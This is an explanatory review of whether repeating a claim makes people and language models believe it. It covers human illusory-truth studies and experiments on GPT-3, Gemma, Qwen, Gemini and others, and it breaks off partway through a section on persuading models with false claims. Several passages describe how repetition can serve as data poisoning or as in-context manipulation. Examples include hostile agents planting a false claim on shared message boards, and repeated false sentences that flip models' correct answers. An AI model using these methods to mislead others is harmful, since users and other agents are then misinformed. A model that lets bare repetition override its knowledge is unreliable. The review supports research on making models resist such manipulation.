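# Whether repetition makes language models believe things, and what that means for poisoning and jailbreaks

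## How repetition changes human belief, and what belief means for a language model

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement truer because they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, and it appears with trivia, news headlines, advertising claims and rumours. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might show a similar effect, since a claim can appear thousands of times in their training data and many times in the text they are given with a question. If repetition alone makes a model treat a claim as true, anyone who can publish a falsehood often enough can change the model's answers. Repetition also matters for data poisoning, which means putting material into training data to change what the trained model says or does, and for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its developer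 trained it to refuse.

### The experiments on people

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave college students 60 plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. One true statement was that lithium is the lightest metal, and one false statement was that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). In three sessions two weeks apart, the students rated how certain they were that each statement was true or false. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, with increases for both true and false statements, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

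Most later experiments use a simpler design, in which participants first read some statements under a pretext, often rating how interesting they are, and later judge the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Researchers then compare either truth ratings of the same statement at its first and second showing, or ratings of old and new statements at the second session. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations for the first comparison and about 0.5 for the second.

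Those figures probably overstate the effect a little. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) analyzed 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that small studies with weak results were missing, the usual sign of selective publication. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is therefore rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect holds for both true and false statements. It is much smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for the trivia and general-knowledge statements used in most experiments (0.41), perhaps because researchers choose trivia that is hard to judge but seldom choose headlines that way. The effect also depends on what people are doing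 when they first encounter a statement, and it nearly disappears if they judge the statement's truth at that point.

### How the effect grows with the number of repetitions

Few experiments before 2021 repeated a statement more than three times, though people often see a slogan or an advertisement more than that. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, the participants rated how true these statements and some new ones were on a scale from 1 to 6.

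| Earlier exposures | Mean truth rating, first experiment (51 people) | Mean truth rating, second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier exposure raised the rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together raised it by another 0.61. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the number of exposures adds roughly the same amount. A logarithmic curve fit individual participants better than a straight line, with an average correlation of 0.56 against 0.47 in the second experiment. But the first exposure had a larger effect than a logarithmic curve predicts. A curve through the first and last ratings in the second experiment would give about 3.9 after one exposure,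 while people gave 4.26. No difference beyond nine exposures was statistically significant, so the ratings could have been rising very slowly or have levelled off. Both samples were also small after many people failed to return for the second session.

More repetition can also backfire. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, and that suspicion lowered their ratings. Readers don't have this suspicion when they see trivia on a plain white screen.

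### Fluency and its rivals

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A sentence is easier to read the second time. People learn over a lifetime that ease and truth tend to go together, so they treat ease as a sign of truth even when, as in these experiments, it comes only from repetition. Some of the best support comes from experiments without repetition, in which people rate a statement as truer when it is in an easily legible font or when the speaker is easy to understand. Researchers can also reverse the effect by teaching participants to connect ease with falsehood, so that repetition lowers their truth ratings.

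A simpler explanation is recognition, where a reader who thinks "I have seen this somewhere" may take that as a reason to believe it. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the perception of having seen a statement before might matter more than whether the reader really has. If either recognition or fluency explains the effect, it should fade as memory fades. Ye and colleagues give pooled estimates of 0.46 for tests straight after exposure, 0.33 later the same day, 0.36 within a week and 0.25 after more than a week, but they find no clear decline once they allow for other differences between the studies.

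Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory explains the effect of repetition through meaning. A statement refers to things already in memory, such as capybaras and marsupials, and reading it strengthens the links between them. The next time someone reads it, its parts fit together better and it seems truer. On this view, a paraphrase should work about as well as an exact copy. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two, though only 16 of their 366 measurements used paraphrases. Fluency theorists can accept this result if repetition makes the idea, rather than the wording, easier to process, so the result is mainly evidence against explanations that rely on surface wording.

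These accounts may describe different stages of one decision. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) applies a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for "true" or "false". Repetition shortened reading times and biased people towards answering "true" from the start. When the analysis included reading time in the decision, repetition also made evidence for "true" build up faster.

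*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can raise judgements of fakeness as well as truth. Psychologists have also long known of the mere exposure effect, in which people give higher ratings of many kinds, such as liking, to things they have met before. An experiment that measures only judgements of truth cannot distinguish this general rise from a specific change in belief.

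### Known facts and absurd claims

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a false statement raised its truth ratings even among people who knew the correct answer. The statements contradicted common knowledge, such as one that gave "sari" as the name of the short skirt worn by Scots. Researchers had assumed for decades that repetition works only when people do not know the answer.

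They explained the result with a model in which fluency comes first: a person consults memory only if the statement does not already feel easy. The competing model puts knowledge first, so that fluency matters only when memory comes up empty. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that ease produces the answer "true", and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. For a false statement, the two models give these chances of a wrong "true":

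- Knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose that people have a 0.9 chance of knowing a statement is false (K) and a 0.5 chance of guessing correctly when they don't know (G), and that repetition raises their chance of relying on fluency (F) from 0.1 to 0.3. If they consult knowledge first, wrong answers rise from 5.5% to 6.5%. If they rely on fluency first, wrong answers rise from 14.5% to 33.5%. Well-known falsehoods should therefore show the difference most clearly, but the older experiments contained few of them. In the 2015 study, a falsehood could count as known if 60% of an earlier sample had got it right.

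Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, reanalysed seven existing data sets. They found a fault in the old knowledge-first model: different values of its parameters F and G gave identical predictions. Once they had fixed this and allowed for falsehoods being harder to recognise than truths, neither model fitted the data clearly better. They therefore ran a new experiment with 198 people that included blatant falsehoods. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones. Only the knowledge-first model fitted this pattern.

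Their second experiment supports their view less well. Helpful hints made 126 students far more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, but both fitted badly by the paper's own test. Together, the evidence from both sides supports only the modest conclusion that knowledge weakens the effect, at least when it is firm, but does not eliminate it.

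Researchers have also disagreed about whether repetition increases belief in highly implausible claims. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) reported that it had no effect on belief in statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, however, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) argued from a simulation and a preregistered experiment that repetition increases belief at every level of plausibility, but that the rating scale hides the increase for very plausible and very implausible statements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, also found an increase for highly implausible statements.

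Aktepe and Heck (2024), in *Modeling the Link between the Plausibility of Statements and the Illusory Truth*, suppose that repetition adds a constant amount on a hidden scale of belief, which a bell curve then converts into yes-or-no answers. If the constant is 0.2 standard deviations, acceptance rises from 50% to 58% for one statement but only from 2% to 3.2% for a less plausible one, an increase that a small experiment would miss. Aktepe and Heck's results varied between their two data sets, so a constant effect is only a possibility. It would also explain why Shechter and Klauer saw the smallest effect for blatant falsehoods, but their comparison did not include this possibility.

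An earlier study found that repetition increased belief about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but the conspiracy theories were less plausible to begin with. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) paired conspiracy theories with equally plausible false trivia and showed both to 296 people. Repetition raised perceived truth from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale for the conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for the trivia. The planned analysis found no significant difference between those gains, though a second analysis found a very small one. Most of the fourfold gap seems to have come from the choice of statements.

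### When repetition is good evidence

Hearing a claim from several people who each looked into it is a very good reason to believe it. Repetition misleads people when they mistake a repeat of the same report for a new one.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a newspaper would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 3. One report gives odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second newspaper investigates separately and also reports the claim, the odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third independent report raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

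If the second and third newspapers instead reprint whatever the first one ran, their copies will follow the first report whether the claim is true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. The probability stays at 25% no matter how many newspapers reprint the report.

Real cases often fall between pure copying and independent reporting. If each of the later newspapers reprints the first report half the time and investigates for itself the other half, its story appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 0.6 if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each later story therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The three stories together give a probability of 37%, much closer to the figure for pure copying than to the one for independent reports. A copy can also be evidence in itself if editors check before they reprint, because true stories then get copied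 more often than false ones. In every case, the strength of the added evidence depends on how much more likely the extra text is if the claim is true than if it is false.

By this standard, the participants in the experiments had almost no evidence for the statements they read. Mikell and Powell (2022) point out in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* that being told something, even by a stranger, is some reason to believe it, but reading it in a true-or-false quiz is not. A list of trivia looks like a list of facts, which might justify the jump in belief after one exposure for Hassan and Barber's participants. But it can't justify any further rise by the twenty-seventh exposure, because nobody had vouched for the statement again. People seem to treat each repetition as a weak extra report. In the example of the hidden scale, going from 50% to 58% is the same as multiplying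 the odds by about 1.4. Outside the laboratory, people also mistake one source repeating a claim for several sources.

A language model can make the same error, called repetition bias, in which it favors an answer because the supporting text appears more often, even though the repeats add no new source.

### Two places where a model can meet a claim

A language model takes text as input and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and computes again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and persist between conversations. The context is the text the model receives when it is used, including the developer's instructions, the user's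 question, earlier turns of the conversation and any accompanying documents.

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The training program checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to raise it. Unless someone filters out the duplicates, a sentence that occurs a thousand times adjusts the weights a thousand times. The error signal for a token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so the adjustments weaken as the prediction improves. These diminishing returns look rather like the human curve, but they concern the wording of a sentence, and only experiments can show how far they carry over to treating its content as true. After the main round of training, developers usually train the model further on smaller collections, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse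 dangerous requests. A repeated claim can also enter the weights during this further training, called finetuning.

Repetition in the context doesn't change a model's weights, but it can change the model's behaviour, because every token the model produces depends on the text before it. When examples in the context cause the change, researchers call it in-context learning. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for documents relevant to a question and places them in the context for the model to answer from. If a search returns five web pages that copy one press release, the same claim appears in the context five times.

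An attacker who gets a claim into a model's weights reaches every user for as long as the model is in service, but must first get text into the training data. A claim in the context affects only that conversation, unless the software saves the text and supplies it again later. Experiments on people don't have this division. Hassan and Barber's participants still had their memories when they came back after a week, whereas a model starts a new conversation with nothing from the previous one. The same experiment on models therefore has to be split into two, one that repeats claims in the training data and one that repeats them in the context.

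### Three meanings of belief

Asking whether a model believes something does not require a view on whether it has an inner life. But the word "believes" covers several measurable things, and they do not always change together. Suppose the claim that the capybara is a marsupial appears many times in a model's context or training data.

The quickest test is a stated rating, in which the experimenter asks the model how true the claim is on a scale from 1 to 6. Human participants are asked the same question, so the results are easy to compare. But a rating is only more text from the model, and it can shift with the wording of the question or a trained habit of caution while the model's answers to ordinary questions about capybaras stay the same.

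The probability that a model gives to an answer is a more sensitive measure of belief than the answer alone. Asked what kind of animal a capybara is, the model might give "rodent" a probability of 0.99 before the repetition and 0.70 after it. Its most likely answer is the same, but its credence, meaning how probable it treats a claim as being, from 0 to 1, has fallen. When a developer does not disclose these probabilities, a researcher can estimate them by asking the question many times and counting the answers.

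Testing whether repetition has changed a model's beliefs involves a problem with no close human counterpart. A model computes the probability of text, and text can be probable without being true. After twenty copies of the sentence about the marsupial, the start of a twenty-first makes the rest very probable because the model is continuing a regular pattern. Only a separate question about the animal can test whether the model's credence has changed.

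In the most demanding sense, a model believes a claim if it uses the claim in reasoning and keeps it when challenged. A model that believed capybaras were marsupials in this sense would infer that they carry their young in a pouch, and would maintain the claim when a user objected that zoologists class them as rodents. To measure how widely a claim affects a model's answers, researchers can ask it a varied set of questions and compute a belief rate, the share of answers in which the model treats the claim as true.

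Mikell and Powell tried a version of the reasoning test on people. They wrote 24 pairs of statements, each made up of a false premise and a second statement that it implied. One premise held that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which wrongly implies that the race continued during the world wars. Another held that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which implies that the shuttle Columbia was not lost in 2003. In their second experiment, 286 people rated how interesting some of the premises were and later judged the truth of the implied statements, which they had not seen before.

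Seeing a premise shifted those judgements in the direction it implied. People became readier to accept the wartime races and less ready to accept the Columbia disaster. Familiarity can hardly explain the drop in acceptance, since anything that felt familiar should have seemed truer. So people had to some degree reasoned from a claim that nobody had asserted to them. Mikell and Powell allow for more modest explanations. Participants may have remembered the premise but forgotten where they had read it, or guessed that the experimenters wanted them to connect it to the claims they were judging.

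The experiment also did not include a challenge. That half of the test matters a great deal for a language model, which can reason from a claim it is only supposing. If a user asks a model to suppose, for the length of a quiz, that capybaras are marsupials, the model can answer that they have pouches and reason consistently from there. When asked afterwards what a capybara really is, it can still answer that it is a rodent.

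## Rating experiments with people and models that have seen a statement before

The most direct way to test a language model for the illusory truth effect is to give it the same experiment psychologists give people. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated by a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to find out whether a language model could stand in for people in research on persuasion.

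### The same quiz for people and GPT-3

The researchers wrote roughly 200 statements and kept 100 that differed widely in how true, interesting, cheerful and important they seemed. Two of them were "London is closer to New York than to Rome" and "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs".

In an exposure phase, each participant rated 32 statements, each for one of four attributes on a six-point scale: truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). In the test phase, they rated 32 statements, half of them repeated from the exposure phase. A statement first rated for interest might then be rated for truth, for importance or for interest again. The human participants lived in the UK and completed both phases online in about ten minutes total.

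GPT-3 needed a different procedure because it retains nothing from one request to the next. The researchers first had it rate the 32 statements of the exposure phase. They then wrote a new prompt that began with a recap of what GPT-3 had rated, such as the interest of a certain statement, and the rating it had given. The request for the second set of ratings followed. Griffin and colleagues also considered finetuning GPT-3 on the statements, but thought this would be more like learning facts at school than like the usual experiment.

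People and GPT-3 disagreed about many statements even without repetition. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it an average of 6.0, the maximum. The experiment does not require them to agree, because it compares ratings of the same statement with and without an earlier exposure.

### Offset and tilt

Most studies of the illusory truth effect report a single average rise. Griffin and colleagues noticed that statements which seemed less true to begin with rose more, so they fitted a straight line with two parameters:

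r' = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is a statement's average rating from participants who had not seen it before, r' is its average rating from those who had, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the rise from r to r' for a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt is the change in that rise for each point a statement starts above the midpoint. A negative tilt means statements that already seem true rise less.

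The estimates below cover statements that participants had first rated for a different attribute.

| Attribute in the test phase | Offset, people | Offset, GPT-3 | Tilt, people | Tilt, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.26 | 0.54 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Interest | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Importance | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.19 |

Suppose participants who haven't seen a statement before give it a truth rating of 2. For people, an earlier exposure raises the rating to 2 + 0.26 + (−0.15 × −1.5), or about 2.5. The same calculation for GPT-3 gives about 2.8. If the rating starts at 5, it rises to only 5.04 for people, but to 5.27 for GPT-3.

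The rise among people is ordinary in size. For comparison, new statements in *The Trajectory of Truth* were rated 4.14 on average and repeated ones 4.52. GPT-3's offset is twice the human one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95 and the human interval from 0.12 to 0.39, so GPT-3 may not have been any more susceptible than people. GPT-3's interval is wide because the effect varied greatly between statements, whereas among people it was very consistent. Griffin and colleagues warn that a list of statements by other researchers might give a different result.

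No attribute other than truth had an offset reliably different from zero, in people or in GPT-3. This counts against mere exposure as the explanation, since it should have raised the other ratings too. But GPT-3's low ratings of sentiment and importance rose, and its high ones fell. Both attributes had a tilt of −0.19, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. The recap may have caused this, since it put a number from a different scale next to each statement. If GPT-3 sometimes copied that number, its ratings would drift towards the average. Copying doesn't explain why the truth ratings rose overall, but it may explain part of their tilt.

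The effect on truth disappeared when participants had also rated the statement's truth at first exposure, with an offset of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for GPT-3. The human result agrees with earlier experiments, but GPT-3's has a simpler explanation, because the recap contained its earlier answer to the same question, which it only had to repeat. GPT-3's estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.44.

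### What the recap can and cannot stand for

Griffin and colleagues discuss several explanations of GPT-3's behaviour without testing them. The network's internal activity may differ the second time it processes a statement, and this may make the answer "true" more likely, which would be a counterpart of fluency in people. GPT-3 may also have learned the pattern from its training text, where repeated statements are often ones people believe. A related explanation is that this pattern is part of what "true" means in ordinary use, since people often apply the word to things they have heard before. Finally, training may have produced the effect by accident, without any such pattern in the text.

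The recap makes it hard to choose between these explanations. People in the experiment had only their memories of the first phase, while GPT-3 had a written record of which statements it had seen and in what task, like a person filling in the second questionnaire with the completed first one in front of them. The recap also stated that GPT-3 had seen the statement before, which is the cue that the recognition account uses to explain the effect in people. The experiment therefore shows that a statement's presence in the context raised GPT-3's truth ratings, but not that the cause was the same as in people.

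If GPT-3 learned the pattern from human text, the effect might also depend on how closely the prompt resembles a psychology experiment, so a second study with a different setting is useful.

### One claim in five news feeds

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested the same 100 statements on four newer models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The first three are small, with about four, seven and eight billion weights, and GPT-5-nano is the smallest GPT-5 model. The researchers classified 65 of the statements as false and 25 as true, and the other 10 are mostly matters of opinion, so if truth ratings rose across the whole set, most of the statements gaining credibility would be false.

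Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate social media users, and Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether these simulated users share this human bias. They told each model to act as a Twitter user and showed it five news feeds, one after another, with four posts in each. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts were different statements that each appeared once. The model chose whether to share each post, comment on it or ignore it, and had to react to at least one post per feed. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale.

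The researchers ran this for every statement and every attribute, with ten different sets of surrounding posts and three identical runs of each set. They also ran the three open models at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). This produced 336,000 ratings but far fewer independent observations, because identical runs gave practically identical ratings and the temperature made no difference.

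The next table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raises Gemma's and Qwen's truth ratings about as much as it raises those of people who have seen a statement equally often. After five exposures, Hassan and Barber's participants rated statements 0.73 points higher on a six-point scale, which is 15% of the scale's range. Gemma's ratings rose by 16% of the range and Qwen's by 17%. However, the people had waited a week before rating the statements, while the models still had all five feeds in their context.

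The change in GPT-5-nano's truth ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, and its interest ratings fell. This result may hold only for bare repetition, because Bouleimen and colleagues cite other work in which long discussions shifted the stated beliefs of the larger GPT-5.

### Separating illusory truth from mere exposure

Mere exposure should raise all four ratings together, while an illusory truth effect should raise truth ratings more than the rest. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most. They conclude that Qwen shows mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. They describe Llama as having a small illusory truth effect and a reversed mere exposure effect. GPT-5-nano shows neither effect.

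The study's classification is less secure than it looks, because it gives Qwen and Llama opposite labels though they are nearly the same on one simple measure of a truth-specific effect. This measure is the rise in the truth rating minus the average rise in the other three ratings. It is 0.51 for Gemma, 0.31 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-5-nano.

Gemma's label is also doubtful, because much of its apparent preference for truth over importance may come from where statements started on each scale. Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted the offset-and-tilt line, with 4 as the midpoint of their longer scale. At the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 for truth and 0.88 for importance, so a statement that started in the middle of both scales would have gained almost equally on both. The averages in the table differ because Gemma's tilt for importance was very steep, at −0.55,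 so statements that started high on that scale gained much less. The offsets and averages are consistent if the average new statement started about half a point above the midpoint for importance and 0.3 points below it for truth. Truth did rise more than interest by either calculation.

Importance is also a doubtful control, because a claim's importance can depend on whether it is true. GPT-3 gave the claim about six-legged spiders the top rating for truth and 5.5 for importance, while people, most of whom knew it was false, gave it 3.0 for importance. If five repetitions led Qwen to treat a claim as more probable, its importance ratings might rise as a result. A rise confined to truth ratings is good evidence against mere exposure, but a rise in several ratings does not rule out a change in belief.

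### Why 6.4% matters

Bouleimen and colleagues also found that repetition, the attribute and the choice of model, including all their combinations, together accounted for 6.4% of the variance in the ratings. Differences between statements accounted for about 24%, and differences between the sets of posts around them about 25%.

A real and sizeable effect can produce a low figure like this. Suppose repetition adds exactly one point to the rating of every repeated statement, a quarter of all ratings are of repeated statements, and ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Repetition then explains 0.25 × 0.75 × 1² / 2² of the variance, or about 5%. The averages in the table are still precise estimates because they are based on so many ratings.

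Because the share is small, Gemma's average rise of 0.98 can't be used to predict how far a particular claim would rise in a particular feed. The choice of unrelated posts around a statement affected its rating about as much as the statement's content did. The average may also differ in other kinds of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of search results. Griffin and colleagues used a single prompt format, so their result for GPT-3 could have depended on that prompt's wording to a similar degree.

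### Role-play and the missing comparison

The models in the second study rated the statements after acting as a social media user, and nothing told them to drop the role first. Bouleimen and colleagues print one full conversation, in which the repeated claim is that a small number of women see more colours than other people. The model ignored the claim in the first three feeds, shared it in the last two and then gave it a 5, "possibly true". Both shares were still in its context when it gave the rating. A person who shares a claim twice usually believes it, so a high rating fits the role. An experiment in which the model reads the same feeds without a role or reactions would show how much of the effect depends on them.

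The second study also had no human group, so its suggestion that Gemma comes closest to human behaviour is based on a comparison with experiments that had a different design.

A more serious gap is that neither study varied the number of repeats. Griffin and colleagues compared one earlier exposure with none, and Bouleimen and colleagues compared five with none, so neither study can show that a second or fifth appearance adds anything to the first. A stranger's post asserts its claim, so even one appearance gives some reason to believe it. If Gemma's ratings rose entirely because of the first feed, the model would be giving strangers' claims a lot of weight but would show no repetition bias. This explanation fits Griffin and colleagues' study less well, because its statements were only items in a questionnaire.

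Both studies also measure only stated ratings, not whether a model that rates a claim a point higher goes on to use it when answering other questions.

### Tests on larger and newer models

The study by Griffin and colleagues was the only earlier direct test of the illusory truth effect in language models that Bouleimen and colleagues knew of. They piloted a small reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) but dropped it because its answers exceeded the length limit. Several other papers from 2026 mention the effect or test something close to it, some with much larger models.

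*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists illusory truth as one of eleven categories of bias but does not measure it. The paper sorts the categories into four families and tests each family with one existing data set. For the family that includes illusory truth, the test is whether a model's choice between two answers depends on which comes first. It did in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. The paper also reports reducing biased responses by 26–32% by changing the models' internal activity, but that result is not evidence about repeated claims either. The benchmark *BAIT* (2026) tests whether models can spot repetition and other bias triggers in news articles, not whether repetition affects the models themselves.

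*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) contains the closest test on a larger model. In it, models read news reports of a claim and decide whether to accept it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of claims after one report, 76% after three copies, 86% after five and 85% after ten. Acceptance rose and then leveled off, much as it does in people. The rating experiments lack this comparison between different numbers of copies.

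Familiarity is an unlikely explanation for Gemini's curve, though. The three copies appeared under the names of three different news outlets. When all three came from one outlet, acceptance was 61%, no higher than after a single report. With a note that the copies had one source, acceptance fell to zero. The note doesn't make a statement any less familiar, so Gemini seems to have treated the copies as separate reports. But the smaller model phi4's acceptance rose from 21% after one report to 62% after three copies from one outlet, so repetition affected it even without the appearance of several sources.

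A model can also keep accepting a claim after one copy is removed, because other copies still support it. In an experiment from *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), several model agents arranged a meeting through shared message boards, and hostile agents among them falsely said that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and asked the same question again. With the full conversation in the context, 58% of the answers were still false. Removing the most influential message reduced this only to 50%, but removing all the messages that supported the claim reduced it to 2%. Because the cases were limited to agents that had already accepted the claim, the 58% is not a general rate of belief.

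The newest models can discount copies almost perfectly when told which reports are copies. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models nearly 3,000 probability puzzles. Each puzzle had two sources that each gave three reports, and each report had a 65% chance of being correct. The prompt stated how far the reports from one source depended on each other. Three agreeing reports from a source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, but only one if they are copies. At two intermediate levels of dependence, the correct weights are 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both using a small amount of reasoning, matched these weights to within 0.01.

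Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Shao and colleagues ran with its reasoning switched off, counted three pure copies of a report as about 2.9 independent reports. If the two possible answers start out equally likely, one report with 65% reliability justifies a probability of 65%, but counting it as 2.9 reports raises that to about 86%. The even cheaper GPT-6 Luna, also run without reasoning, made the opposite mistake at the intermediate levels, giving agreeing reports too little weight. Size and reasoning varied together in this comparison, so it can't show which of them prevents double counting. The puzzles also label every report by source, whereas in a news feed or a page of search results, a model first has to work out which texts are copies.

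## Known facts contradicted again and again in a conversation

In the tests with news reports and probability puzzles, the models' only information about a claim came from the reports. Repetition might have less effect when a model already has a firm answer, just as it seems to have less effect on people when they judge blatant falsehoods. Several research groups have tested this by checking that a model answers a question correctly and then contradicting the answer in its context. The two experiments that come closest to isolating repetition are from 2023 and 2024, and they used models that are now far behind the best ones.

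### Up to ten copies of a false sentence

In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) put 1,000 trivia questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-2-13B. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly, from 79% of them for GPT-4o to 43% for Llama-2-13B. They then asked those questions again, each preceded by one, two, five or ten copies of a false sentence. For example, they asked who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* after a sentence naming Alfred Hitchcock instead of Stanley Kubrick.

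The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| One unrelated sentence | 95.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| False sentence, once | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| False sentence, twice | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| False sentence, five times | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
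| False sentence, ten times | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

Llama-2-13B got 17% of the questions wrong when simply asked again, so some of its answers were already unstable. The other three models had stable answers but still changed many of them to wrong ones when repeatedly contradicted.

The first copy lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and the next nine lowered it by another 23.4, so repetition accounts for more than three quarters of the loss. For Llama-2-13B, the drops were 47.0 and 20.1 points, so repetition accounts for 30%. Percentage points understate the first copy's effect on GPT-4o, because when accuracy is near 100%, a large fall in odds produces only a small fall in points. The first copy divided GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer by 6.5, the second divided them by 3.7, and the remaining eight together divided them by only 1.4. Like the human curve, this one is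 steep at first and then nearly flat.

The second copy had no source and no new content, so it gave GPT-4o no further reason to doubt Kubrick. The drop in accuracy that followed is repetition bias in the model's answers. It may not be a change of belief, because a sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where the expected answer is the one in the text. Fastowski and Kasneci also tried a version of the prompt that asked for the true answer. With it, GPT-4o got 81.0% right after ten copies instead of 68.7%, recovering about two fifths of the accuracy it had lost. Llama-2-13B gained less than two percentage points.

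Repetition also made the models more certain of their wrong answers, as measured by token probabilities. Fastowski and Kasneci suspect that the models become convinced of the false information. But a model can copy a repeated name without believing the claim, and they also say that prompting leaves the model's internal knowledge unchanged. As a defence, a developer could watch for unusual uncertainty, which might reveal a single false sentence but would be less likely to reveal ten copies of it.

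### Repeating a claim and arguing for it

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared repetition with argument in *The Earth is Flat because*. They started with 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer and tested five models on the ones each model got right. Every conversation opened with a plain false statement. Over the next three turns, a simulated user either repeated the statement, prefaced with "I believe", or supported it with new passages written by GPT-4. These passages used invented evidence (a logical appeal), claims of expertise (a credibility appeal) or an emotional story.

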